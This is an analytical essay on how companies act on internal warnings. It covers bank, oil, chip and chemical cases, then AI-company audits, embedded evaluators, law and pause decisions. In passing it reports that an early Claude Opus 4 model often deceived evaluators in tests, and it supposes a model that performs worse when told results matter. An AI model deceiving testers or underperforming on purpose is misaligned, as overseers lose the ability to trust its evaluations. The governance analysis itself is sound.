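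Firms with large unexpected losses had also typically been under competitive pressure to expand quickly or defend a leading market position. In some, business units freely exceeded limits on how much they could hold. This is some of the better evidence that rivalry can draw attention away from risk, because the supervisors could compare these firms with others in the same markets. But the supervisors already knew which firms had lost money when they asked their questions, and managers who had just lost billions may have blamed competitive pressure to excuse themselves.

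The supervisors also finished their earlier review before the worst of the crisis. By the time the Senior Supervisors Group published its follow-up, *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009), most major financial institutions had needed some form of assistance. Acting early on mortgages did not guarantee that a firm was ready for a general loss of funding. For the follow-up, supervisors asked twenty firms to assess their own risk management and found the answers too positive overall.

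### Ten losing days at Goldman Sachs

Goldman Sachs is the best-documented firm that moved early, because a Senate investigation published its internal emails. In December 2006 its mortgage department had a net position of about $6 billion that would lose money if subprime securities fell. Some of its traders had been pessimistic since the summer. In September, managers had discussed whether to get out of their positions or "double down", according to the 2011 report of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. They passed on some of the risk by creating a new CDO, but most of it remained.

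Goldman Sachs recalculated the market value of nearly everything it held each day, and controllers separate from the traders were responsible for the prices. David Viniar, the chief financial officer, read the firm's profit and loss figures every day. In early December they showed that the mortgage department had lost money ten days in a row. The firm's standard risk measure looked much less alarming. Craig Broderick, the chief risk officer, later recalled that it implied a 95 percent chance that the department would lose no more than about $13 million in a day, according to Hinkley's (2010) interview summary, *Interview of Craig Broderick, Chief Risk Officer*.

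On 13 December a member of the risk staff emailed Viniar and Broderick an analysis of the mortgage department's main risks, after going through it with three colleagues. The next day Viniar spent about two hours with mortgage managers, controllers and risk staff. That evening the head of the mortgage department emailed a list of seven follow-ups, reproduced in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010). The department was to sell more of its holdings and price the assets it was storing for future CDOs about once a week instead of once a quarter. Viniar wrote that one large position was "reasonably sensible but is just too big" and that the firm might have to spend a little to shrink it.

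The people at the meeting could justify a smaller position without proving that the market would collapse, because prices had become more volatile than the firm expected. According to *Testimony by David A. Viniar to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations*, they reached no definite conclusion about where prices were going. The engineers who worried about the space shuttle Columbia, by contrast, had to show that the flight was unsafe.

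Within about a month the department had sold or offset most of its exposure. By the end of February it held a net position of $10 billion that would gain if the market fell, according to the Senate investigators. Viniar had asked the department only to get "closer to home", meaning roughly neutral, but its traders saw a chance to profit. Goldman Sachs replied that its short positions, which gained from falling prices, were largely offset by other positions, HousingWire reported. Either way, the risk function deserves credit for the reduced exposure, but not for all the money the traders made afterwards.

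Viniar said that the firm's success had nothing to do with foresight and credited daily pricing and discipline. He had reasons to say so, since he ran risk management and senators were accusing the firm of betting against its clients. But the emails support his account of the order of events, because people wrote them before anyone knew how the crisis would turn out.

The firm's position in the market probably also helped. In 2006 it handled 30 to 40 percent of the trading in the ABX, a new index of subprime securities, and many of the hedge funds it dealt with were betting that prices would fall. It therefore knew a lot about what other investors feared. This looks like crowding in, because the information that made the firm a strong competitor also helped it see the danger.

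The same people with the same system did worse at reducing the risk from loans to heavily indebted companies. Broderick said they still held a lot of that risk in December 2007. He also recalled that the firm decided in 2005 to insure itself against a failure of the insurer AIG, which for some time looked like a waste of money.

### Rivals that knew and carried on

While Goldman Sachs was selling, some competitors were adding to their holdings. Citigroup and Merrill Lynch reduced their mortgage exposure in some departments but increased it in others, and both banks and UBS kept more and more super-senior layers, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Early 2007*.

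UBS had studied its competitors carefully. In a report to shareholders, quoted by the blog The Recapitulator (2008), it said it had recognized in 2005 that it trailed its rivals most in fixed income, the business that includes mortgage securities. Outside consultants measured how far its revenue lagged. The gap was presumably real, but a full comparison also has to include risk, which is much harder for outsiders to observe than revenue. If rivals earned more because they took more risk, a bank that matched their revenue in the same way would take on their risk too.

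Lehman Brothers, another investment bank, made a more deliberate choice. Its managers knew of the growing mortgage problems as early as 2006 but took on more risk "to pick up ground and improve its competitive position", according to the court-appointed examiner's report, as quoted by the training company Financial Training Partners. Buying when competitors are frightened can be a good strategy, and the examiner, Anton Valukas, treated Lehman's decisions as serious errors of business judgment rather than breaches of duty. The firm went bankrupt on 15 September 2008.

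Lehman had strong safeguards on paper. It measured its risk every day against a firm-wide limit. Valukas (2010) told Congress that Lehman had assured its regulator in writing that the limit was binding and "could not be exceeded under any circumstances". But Lehman exceeded it, and the board did not know for several months in 2007. The Economist (2010) reported that executives later raised the limit using a new method based on optimistic revenue projections. The firm also left many of its hardest-to-sell assets out of its stress tests, which estimate losses in bad conditions.

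Reporting lines may explain part of the contrast. In 2006 and 2007, Lehman's risk function reported to the head of a business line, whereas at Goldman Sachs it reported to Viniar, who didn't run a trading business. But the two firms differed in many other ways, including their funding and their holdings of commercial property, so the comparison can't show how much the reporting line mattered.

### Shell before the oil shock

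Planners at the oil company Shell tried to change how executives thought before a danger arrived. Pierre Wack, who led this work, described it in *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985). By the early 1970s his team doubted that the oil-exporting countries would keep raising production to meet demand. Several of these countries could not usefully spend the extra income, and oil left in the ground might be worth more later.

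In 1972 the planners presented Shell's top managers with two groups of scenarios. In one, the price of oil rose sharply within a few years. In the other, the steady growth of earlier decades continued, but only if several very unlikely things happened together, such as enormous new oil discoveries, which Wack called "miracles". Executives could still plan for steady growth, but the burden of proof was now on them to defend the miracles their plans required. The planners did not have to predict exactly when the price would rise.

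War broke out in the Middle East in October 1973, several Arab states cut off oil supplies, and by January the price of oil had roughly quadrupled. According to Wack, Shell understood sooner than its competitors that demand would grow more slowly, so it was quicker to hold back on new refineries. Holding back meant giving up growth, which Shell might have regretted if the price had fallen again.

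Accounts differ on how much the scenarios changed Shell's decisions. Wack acknowledged that many managers found them interesting but went on much as before until the shock came. Michael Jefferson, a former chief economist at Shell, questioned parts of the familiar story in *Shell scenarios: What really happened in the 1970s* (2012). The scenarios also did not protect Shell from other bad energy investments, since it bought into an American nuclear reactor business at about the time of the shock and lost heavily on it. The scenarios most plausibly sped up Shell's response after October 1973 more than they changed what it did beforehand, though even this reading relies largely on the account of Wack, who ran them.

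### Intel's exit from memory chips

The chip maker Intel changed course largely because of a rule for allocating factory space. The management scholar Robert Burgelman reconstructed the case in *Fading Memories* (1994). Intel had built its early success on DRAM, a type of memory chip, but Japanese competitors pushed its share of that market down from about 83 percent in 1974 to about 1 percent in 1984.

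Intel's production planners gave factory capacity to the products that earned the most per unit of capacity. As memory prices fell, they followed this rule and shifted capacity to microprocessors month after month. No executive had decided to leave the memory business, and many still thought of Intel as a memory company. By the time they considered whether to leave, memory was a small part of what the factories made.

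Andrew Grove recounts in *Only the Paranoid Survive* (1996) that in 1985, when he was Intel's president, he asked the chief executive, Gordon Moore, what a successor would do if the board replaced them both. Moore answered that the successor would get Intel out of memory chips, and Grove asked why they shouldn't do it themselves. Intel closed factories, dismissed thousands of employees and lost money in 1986, but microprocessors later made it far larger.

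The rule worked because it took effect without anyone having to win an argument with the founders. It was also slow, since Intel lost market share for a decade before its leaders drew the conclusion. The unwelcome warning was about rivals, so watching competitors also meant watching the danger. A similar rule would not protect outsiders, because harm to them does not reduce a product's profit margin unless a court, a regulator or angry customers make the company pay for it.

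### DuPont and the ozone layer

The chemical company DuPont faced a warning about harm to people outside the firm. It was the largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health by damaging the ozone layer.

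Three US senators reminded DuPont of this promise in early 1988. On 4 March its chairman, Richard Heckert, replied that the evidence did not yet call for dramatic cuts. On 15 March an international panel organized by NASA reported that ozone had declined over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Mack McFarland, a DuPont atmospheric scientist, had been involved in the panel's work and could explain it to his managers. On 24 March, DuPont announced that it would phase out the most harmful CFCs.

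James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe gave a commercial explanation for DuPont's decision to give up CFC sales in *There's Money in the Air* (1997). CFCs were an ordinary product with modest profits. Substitutes would sell for more, and DuPont was well placed to make them. Governments had also agreed in the Montreal Protocol of September 1987 to halve CFC use by about the end of the century, so competitors could not take over all of DuPont's sales.

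These facts explain why DuPont could afford to stop, but nearly all of them were already true on 4 March, when it refused. The panel's findings explain the timing better. Yet the promise and the early science had not led the company to stop for fourteen years, and it had cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed less likely. DuPont probably needed both the evidence and a commercial interest in stopping. If so, the case gives little reason to expect a company to act on evidence alone when its rivals can continue.

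| Case | Who raised the warning | How it reached someone with power | What acting cost | What rivals were doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, 2006 | Controllers' daily figures and risk staff | Directly to the chief financial officer, who called a meeting the next day | Small losses on sales | Some also retreating, others buying more |
| Shell, 1972 | Planning staff | Presentations to top managers | Growth in refining | Planning for continued growth |
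| Intel, 1985 | Falling profits on memory chips | A rule moved capacity first, and executives followed | Factories, thousands of jobs, a loss in 1986 | Japanese firms were taking the market |
| DuPont, 1988 | Outside scientists | Through a company scientist who had worked with them | A profitable product, though with a chance to sell substitutes | Facing the same treaty |

### Systems for reporting problems

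A handful of famous cases can't show what usually happens. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied a much larger group in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), using more than a million records from NAVEX Global, which runs hotlines and similar systems for employees to report misconduct at work. They compared how heavily employees of American companies used these systems with what later happened to the companies.

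Companies whose employees used the reporting system more had fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. Those whose use was one standard deviation higher had about 7 percent fewer significant lawsuits over the next three years and paid about 20 percent less in settlements. On this evidence, a rise in reports is more likely to mean that employees trust the system enough to use it than that the company is getting worse.

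The study does not establish that the reports prevented the lawsuits. A well-run company may both encourage reports and break fewer laws, and statistical controls can adjust only for differences that researchers can measure. Many of the reports also concerned ordinary workplace matters, such as harassment or theft. A tester who is uneasy about a new product may not think of the problem as misconduct, so she would need another channel to report it. Counting lawsuits and fines also misses any harm that nobody makes the company pay for.

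### Four features and how each can fail

Independent measurement contributed to three of the four successes. Goldman Sachs had controllers who did not share the traders' interest in high prices, Intel used profit figures that reflected what customers would pay, and DuPont's evidence came from a panel it did not control. But the firms the supervisors examined in 2007 also had independent risk staff, and some still lost enormous sums. In those firms, risk staff had less contact with the people who ran the business, and managers did not challenge prices that came from outside. Independent measurement gives a company less biased figures, but someone with authority still has to ask for them and believe them.

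Direct access to decision-makers saved time. The risk analysis at Goldman Sachs reached Viniar a day before the meeting, without passing through managers who might have softened it. Sherron Watkins also reached the chairman of the energy company Enron, Kenneth Lay, directly. In August 2001 she warned him in writing that accounting scandals might destroy the company, and then met him in person. Lay referred the matter to a law firm that had advised on some of the same transactions, and the firm saw no need for a broader investigation. Enron went bankrupt that December. Watkins's warning may have come too late to save the company, but it shows that a leader can receive a clear warning and still refer it to someone with a reason to find nothing wrong.

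Agreeing on triggers in advance helps because it settles how much evidence is enough before a particular deal is at stake. Intel's capacity rule worked this way. Goldman Sachs managers treated repeated unexplained losses as a reason to investigate, though no formal rule required a meeting after ten losing days. Firms also have to decide how sensitive a trigger should be. A bank that sets its trigger at a loss it expects on one trading day in twenty will set it off about twelve times a year, compared with two or three times if it chooses one day in a hundred. One firm told the supervisors that the more sensitive setting was a useful early warning because managers asked questions each time it went off.

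Lehman moved its trigger, and Goldman Sachs also let its mortgage department exceed its risk limits several times in 2007, when the department was making money. An exception can be sensible, since a limit may be badly designed. It matters who can grant one and whether anyone outside the business finds out. A limit is only a reminder if the executives it restrains can raise it without telling the board.

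The last item on the list is the authority to stop an activity. Viniar could order the mortgage department to shrink its position, and Grove and Moore could close a business. On the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, any worker could halt an operation that seemed unsafe. On 20 April 2010 the crew and the well's managers misread a pressure test that indicated oil and gas could enter the well. Nobody stopped the work because nobody understood that they needed to, and the explosion that evening killed eleven people.

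In each of these failures, the firm had one feature but lacked another that was needed to make the first useful. Deepwater Horizon's crew could stop work but misjudged the measurement, while Lehman had the measurement but did not act at the threshold it had set. This suggests that the features work better together. The hypothesis is reasonable, but it is easy to find a missing feature in any company after it has failed.

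### False alarms and other people's losses

Business historians write about warnings that came true. A firm that gave up a profitable product because of a danger that never appeared makes a dull case study, and often nobody can tell whether the precaution worked or was unnecessary. The published cases therefore exaggerate how often a company gains by acting on a warning.

Suppose that firms act on 100 warnings, only 10 of which are correct, and that each response costs 1 unit. If each correct warning prevents a loss of 20 units, the firms spend 100 units and save 200. If each prevents a loss of only 5, they spend 100 and save 50, so they would have done better to ignore every warning. The 10 correct warnings would make equally good stories either way, so a company has to judge separately whether the danger is serious enough to justify some false alarms. Once it has decided that it is, the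 cases can show how a warning got through.

Accepting more false alarms is worthwhile when the potential harm is large, but a company has less incentive to accept them when the harm would fall on outsiders. At Goldman Sachs, Shell and Intel, ignoring a warning would have hurt the company's own finances. Their examples therefore tend to overstate how readily an AI company would act on a warning that its model could help someone attack a hospital or a power grid.

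Goldman Sachs's warning system did what its designers wanted, but the firm also got rid of much of its risk by passing it on, so the losses fell partly on other people. It kept creating mortgage securities and selling them to clients while reducing its own exposure. One of these securities, a $1 billion CDO called Timberwolf, lost 80 percent of its value within five months. In October 2007 an employee wrote that clients had lost more than $1 billion on five trades. The firm denied that it had bet against its clients, many of whom were professional investors who had made their own judgments.

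An AI company could respond to a warning in the same way. If its testers found that a new model was unusually good at breaking into computer networks, it could strengthen its own network, add a contract clause making customers responsible for misuse, and release the model on schedule. This could happen even if independent measurement, direct access, a trigger and stop authority all worked as designed. To prevent it, the company would have to include harm to outsiders in its measurements and its trigger, and give stop authority to someone who has a duty to those outsiders.

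## Which of these designs AI companies have adopted, and when they have acted

On paper, the leading AI companies have some version of most of the features that helped firms in other industries act on warnings. Their capability thresholds are triggers agreed in advance, and at OpenAI and Anthropic at least one body or official has the authority to order a stop. Independent measurement came later, when outside evaluators began working inside the companies on any scale in the second half of 2026. Hardly anyone, though, has the job of checking whether these arrangements work in practice, which internal auditors do in most large firms.

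### Internal audit

Internal auditors examine how a company makes decisions and controls its risks, and they report to the board instead of the managers they examine. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) describes how this could work for catastrophic risks from AI. The head of audit studies the company's risks, lists the activities that auditors could review, and proposes a plan for the coming months. Once the board approves the plan, the auditors carry out the reviews and report their findings to the board.

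Auditors could work at three levels, checking whether tests of a model's dangerous abilities reflect its real behaviour, whether systems such as access controls and monitoring work in daily use, and whether the company follows its own rules on who can approve, delay or override a release. According to Gomez and colleagues, model reviews go out of date fastest, need scarce specialists and can delay a launch. Governance reviews cost least and stay valid longest, because decision rules change slowly and ordinary audit methods work for them.

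Governance reviews would also produce evidence that outsiders lack. In the hypothetical case of the tester who found that a model did worse when it was told its results mattered, an auditor could check whether she had to report the gap, who received her report, and whether the executive recorded a reason for going ahead. The auditor could then compare release decisions before and after a rival's launch to see whether the company had started to demand more proof of danger.

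Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major model releases come about every 110 days, so an annual audit would cover three or more of them. At OpenAI, about six weeks passed between the first known warning in late May 2026 and the attack on Hugging Face. Auditors who reviewed security alerts every month might have found that warning in time, but annual auditors could have done so only if their audit happened to fall within those six weeks.

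AI companies seem to have adopted few of these designs so far. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found that AI companies commissioned outside tests of particular models and obtained security certificates, but saw little evidence that anyone checked the companies' governance or their compliance with their own safety frameworks. Listed companies normally have internal auditors, but these auditors often concentrate on financial controls, so an AI company that went public wouldn't necessarily involve them in safety decisions.

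Auditors also have no power to stop a release, and they may struggle to stay independent in a fast-moving company run by its founders. One option is to employ a head of audit who hires outside specialists for technical reviews, though this lets more outsiders see sensitive information.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Outside testers used to see most models only shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such late tests could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, and a tester who has only the model can't check, for example, whether the company's monitoring covers every use of it.

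In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access" to Anthropic and compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Altman then made a similar promise for OpenAI. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Altman's promise as a response to Anthropic's, which would make it a case of crowding in. But the Hugging Face attack had also put OpenAI under pressure to give outsiders access.

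Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying Accenture, though Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. An evaluator that depends on one client for a large contract has a financial incentive to judge that client leniently.

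On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that a team from METR, the nonprofit that had complained about how little time it had with o3, now had employee-like access. The six team members have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR publishes its own conclusions and that Anthropic can't veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

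A month before the announcement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges also considered METR too small and pointed out that Anthropic can take back any authority it grants. The last objection is the most serious, because a bank has no such power over its government supervisor. METR can still publish an unwelcome conclusion, as it did in November, but it knows that Anthropic decides whether it may return.

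On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms vary, and most are narrower than Anthropic's terms for METR.

| Evaluator | Access | Who writes the public report | What may be missing from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | METR | Sensitive findings that Anthropic requires it to redact |
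| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Apollo Research | Confidential information, and employees' statements that OpenAI won't confirm |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected safety tests | Transluce | Non-public information, and all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
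| METR at OpenAI | Records and intermediate versions from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR | Confidential information |

Goodfire studies what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thought this arrangement looked more like contract work than outside oversight.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on each request for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research has a similar right to explain the limits of its work, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). These rights let readers tell whether an evaluator found no problems or wasn't allowed to look for them.

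Critics focused on evaluators' limited access to employees' conversations. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the evaluators seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In the sycophancy case, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone discussed the problem in a Slack channel, while the formal test results looked good. An evaluator who had every test result but no access to Slack could therefore have missed the clearest warning. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

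Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that her manager cut a test short because a rival was about to release a model. If the manager never wrote down the reason, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation to publish it, although it could disclose that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. Evidence that competition displaced safety work may therefore be especially hard to publish.

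Transluce will, however, send its complete, unredacted findings to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, and can raise concerns with the committee directly. Regular reports like this would make the committee less dependent on briefings from OpenAI's executives, but this first one covers only six weeks of work on one set of tests.

### What the law requires

Companies can withdraw from voluntary arrangements, but two sets of legal rules now cover some of the same matters. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to companies that have trained a model with very large amounts of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million.

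These companies must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they govern its use. They must also regularly give the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an authority within 24 hours instead of the usual 15 days.

SB 53 protects employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their company may not punish them for telling the authorities, or a colleague with power to investigate, about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. It must also give them an internal channel for reporting concerns anonymously, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. If a report accuses an officer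 or director, the company does not have to share it with that person.

The anonymous channel lets employees bypass a manager who would prefer not to pass on a warning. But an engineer on a product team who notices something strange may not count as a protected employee under these rules. The channel is also better suited to someone who believes there is a serious danger than to a tester who merely feels that a model is slightly off. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, about what OpenAI took in every 20 minutes in the second quarter.

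The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

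Commitment 8 of the Code requires signatories to decide who oversees severe risks, who manages them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance that it is adequate. Gomez and colleagues note that the results of the assurance must go to the board or an equivalent body, but that the company may choose who provides it. The Code names a head of internal audit as one possibility.

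The Code also describes an executive who monitors risk and does not run research or product development. Some companies have separated these roles less strictly. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer was also its chief science officer, and OpenAI reportedly placed safety under its chief research officer. Both companies could still meet the standard by giving the monitoring job to someone else.

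Under the Code, signs of a healthy risk culture include reminding staff of the whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against workers who take well-founded concerns to the authorities. Signatories also promise to proceed with a model only if they judge its severe risks acceptable. Neither SB 53 nor the Code requires a company to give any particular safety official the power to stop a release.

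### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with stronger safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. Its tests had not established that the model crossed the threshold for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but Anthropic could no longer clearly rule this out, so it acted as though the model had.

Anthropic added filters that block help with such weapons, along with more than 100 security measures to protect the model from theft, rather than delay the release. In research published that January, it had estimated that an earlier version of the filters increased the computation needed to answer users by about 24 percent. Under its policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer were responsible for the decision.

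The trigger explains why Anthropic acted on this model and not its predecessors better than commercial interest does, though a company that sells to large businesses may benefit from a reputation for caution. However, about a week before the release, Anthropic narrowed its security standard so that it no longer covered insiders with extensive access to the systems that handle its models. Such insiders are hard to stop, so the change may have been realistic, but Anthropic made it just when the standard was about to apply.

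Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, also tested an early version of Opus 4 and advised against releasing it, even inside the company, because it deceived people so often in tests where deception was useful. Apollo saw the model early enough for Anthropic to change it, and Anthropic reported that it had largely fixed the problem in the final version.

In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected technology and cybersecurity companies because of the model's hacking ability, according to the news summary *OpenAI plans staggered rollout of new model over cybersecurity risk*. This restriction was the safeguard, and it meant that Anthropic gave up general sales of the model for a time. OpenAI was also planning to offer its more capable cybersecurity models by invitation only.

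A commercial explanation is more plausible for Mythos Preview than for Opus 4. A company may want to start with a few large customers anyway if a model is expensive to run, and news that a model is too dangerous to sell is good advertising. It is unclear how much revenue Anthropic gave up. But the choice of customers fits the stated reason, because cybersecurity companies could use the time to repair weaknesses before attackers had a similar tool. They may not have had long, since an executive at the security company Palo Alto Networks expected a comparable model to be available within weeks or months.

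### OpenAI's pause over Astra

OpenAI's pause in August 2026 went further, because it affected development as well as release. On 7 August the company said it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, at which a model can find and exploit unknown software flaws without human help. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Altman wrote that the company needed "a little longer" to release Astra safely.

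On 18 August OpenAI gave details of a broader slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was keeping many projects involving Astra or cybersecurity on hold until they met the new rules, in addition to the two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release and the hold on its largest planned run. Some of the paused training had resumed by the time of the announcement, while OpenAI used smaller runs to study how models behaved and whether the new safeguards worked.

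Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its AI development over safety. OpenAI had committed in its Preparedness Framework to pausing development at the Critical level. Like Anthropic with Opus 4, OpenAI acted before it was certain that the model had crossed the threshold, but it paused only some of the work. Public accounts attribute the decision to the company, so it is hard to tell whether the Safety Advisory Group, Altman or the board's committee had the decisive say.

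OpenAI told reporters that the new measures were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack. But in its announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it gave that attack and the evidence about Astra as the two reasons for the slowdown. Astra had no part in the attack, so OpenAI acted on Astra in anticipation of harm, while the wider tightening was at least partly a response to harm that had already happened.

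Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI estimates its new monitoring system adds about 20 percent to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. The financial cost of the pause is harder to estimate. OpenAI's revenue was $6.7 billion in the second quarter, or about $1 billion every two weeks, but its existing products stayed on sale. Altman expected to release new models soon and said the slowdown would affect later ones.

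Yicai reported two sceptical explanations for the pause that circulated online. One was that it was marketing, since calling a model too dangerous to finish implies that it is very powerful. The other was that companies could use safety as an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has paused a run because it is dangerous or because the results are disappointing.

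Neither publicity nor a failed run explains everything OpenAI did. It didn't need to use a fifth more computing power on monitoring to get publicity, and a failed run would not explain why it restricted work on a model that was close to release. It also told the White House about the planned delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Fear of another attack is a stronger commercial motive. Caution may have been cheaper as well as safer, because a second incident like the one involving Hugging Face could have led to lawsuits and new laws.

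OpenAI paused even though pressure from rivals gave it good reason to speed up. Yicai cited reports that OpenAI's operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion in a quarter and that some investors wanted it to catch up with Anthropic, whose second-quarter revenue exceeded $11.5 billion. The pause is therefore some of the best evidence that a warning can outweigh competitive pressure, at least for a few weeks and soon after a public embarrassment.

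### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

Astra reached its threshold because of test results, but Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research can also be met if the company only expects the speed-up. Anthropic declared on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on such an expectation and not on observations of current models. A rule that anticipates risk in this way could give a company time to prepare, which would ease the timing problem that Levinthal and March described.

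METR's work earlier in the year makes the declaration look less far-sighted. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from AI models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but considered the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

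The public version of Anthropic's August risk report stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

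If the estimate of 1.97 could be wrong by a few tenths in either direction, the true figure is almost as likely to be above 2 as below it. "Not yet" suggests a safety margin that the company's own numbers did not support. With Opus 4, Anthropic had acted because it could not rule out a danger.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold at that time. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that the threshold for a dramatic acceleration seemed to have been crossed already (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). If Cotra is right, what Anthropic forecast had already begun.

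METR published its own measurements the same day. Over eleven weeks, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied data on test scores, computing power and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

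The main evidence is an index that combines many test scores. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, but the figure drops to 1.4 when the calculation includes other developers' models. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR was confident the cause was not faster growth in training compute, and that it found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. The tests mostly have clear right answers, so progress on messier work could be slower.

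Five days later, Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold. The timing suggests that METR's findings may have contributed, but Anthropic made the statement in a securities filing, and companies that sell shares can be sued for hiding important risks from investors. The declaration did not itself stop any work, and Anthropic's firmest promises to delay still depend on its rivals.

Competition also limited what the public could learn from METR. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. That is a safety reason if faster rivals make a catastrophe more likely, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, so readers can't tell from its explanation which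 motive mattered more. In an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR reported that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment, and METR acknowledged that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during the process and declined it. A colleague without that conflict checked this person's work.

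METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. The company regards information about computing power as commercially sensitive, which may fully explain the decision. But tracking that split over several years would provide some of the most direct evidence on whether competition is crowding out safety work.
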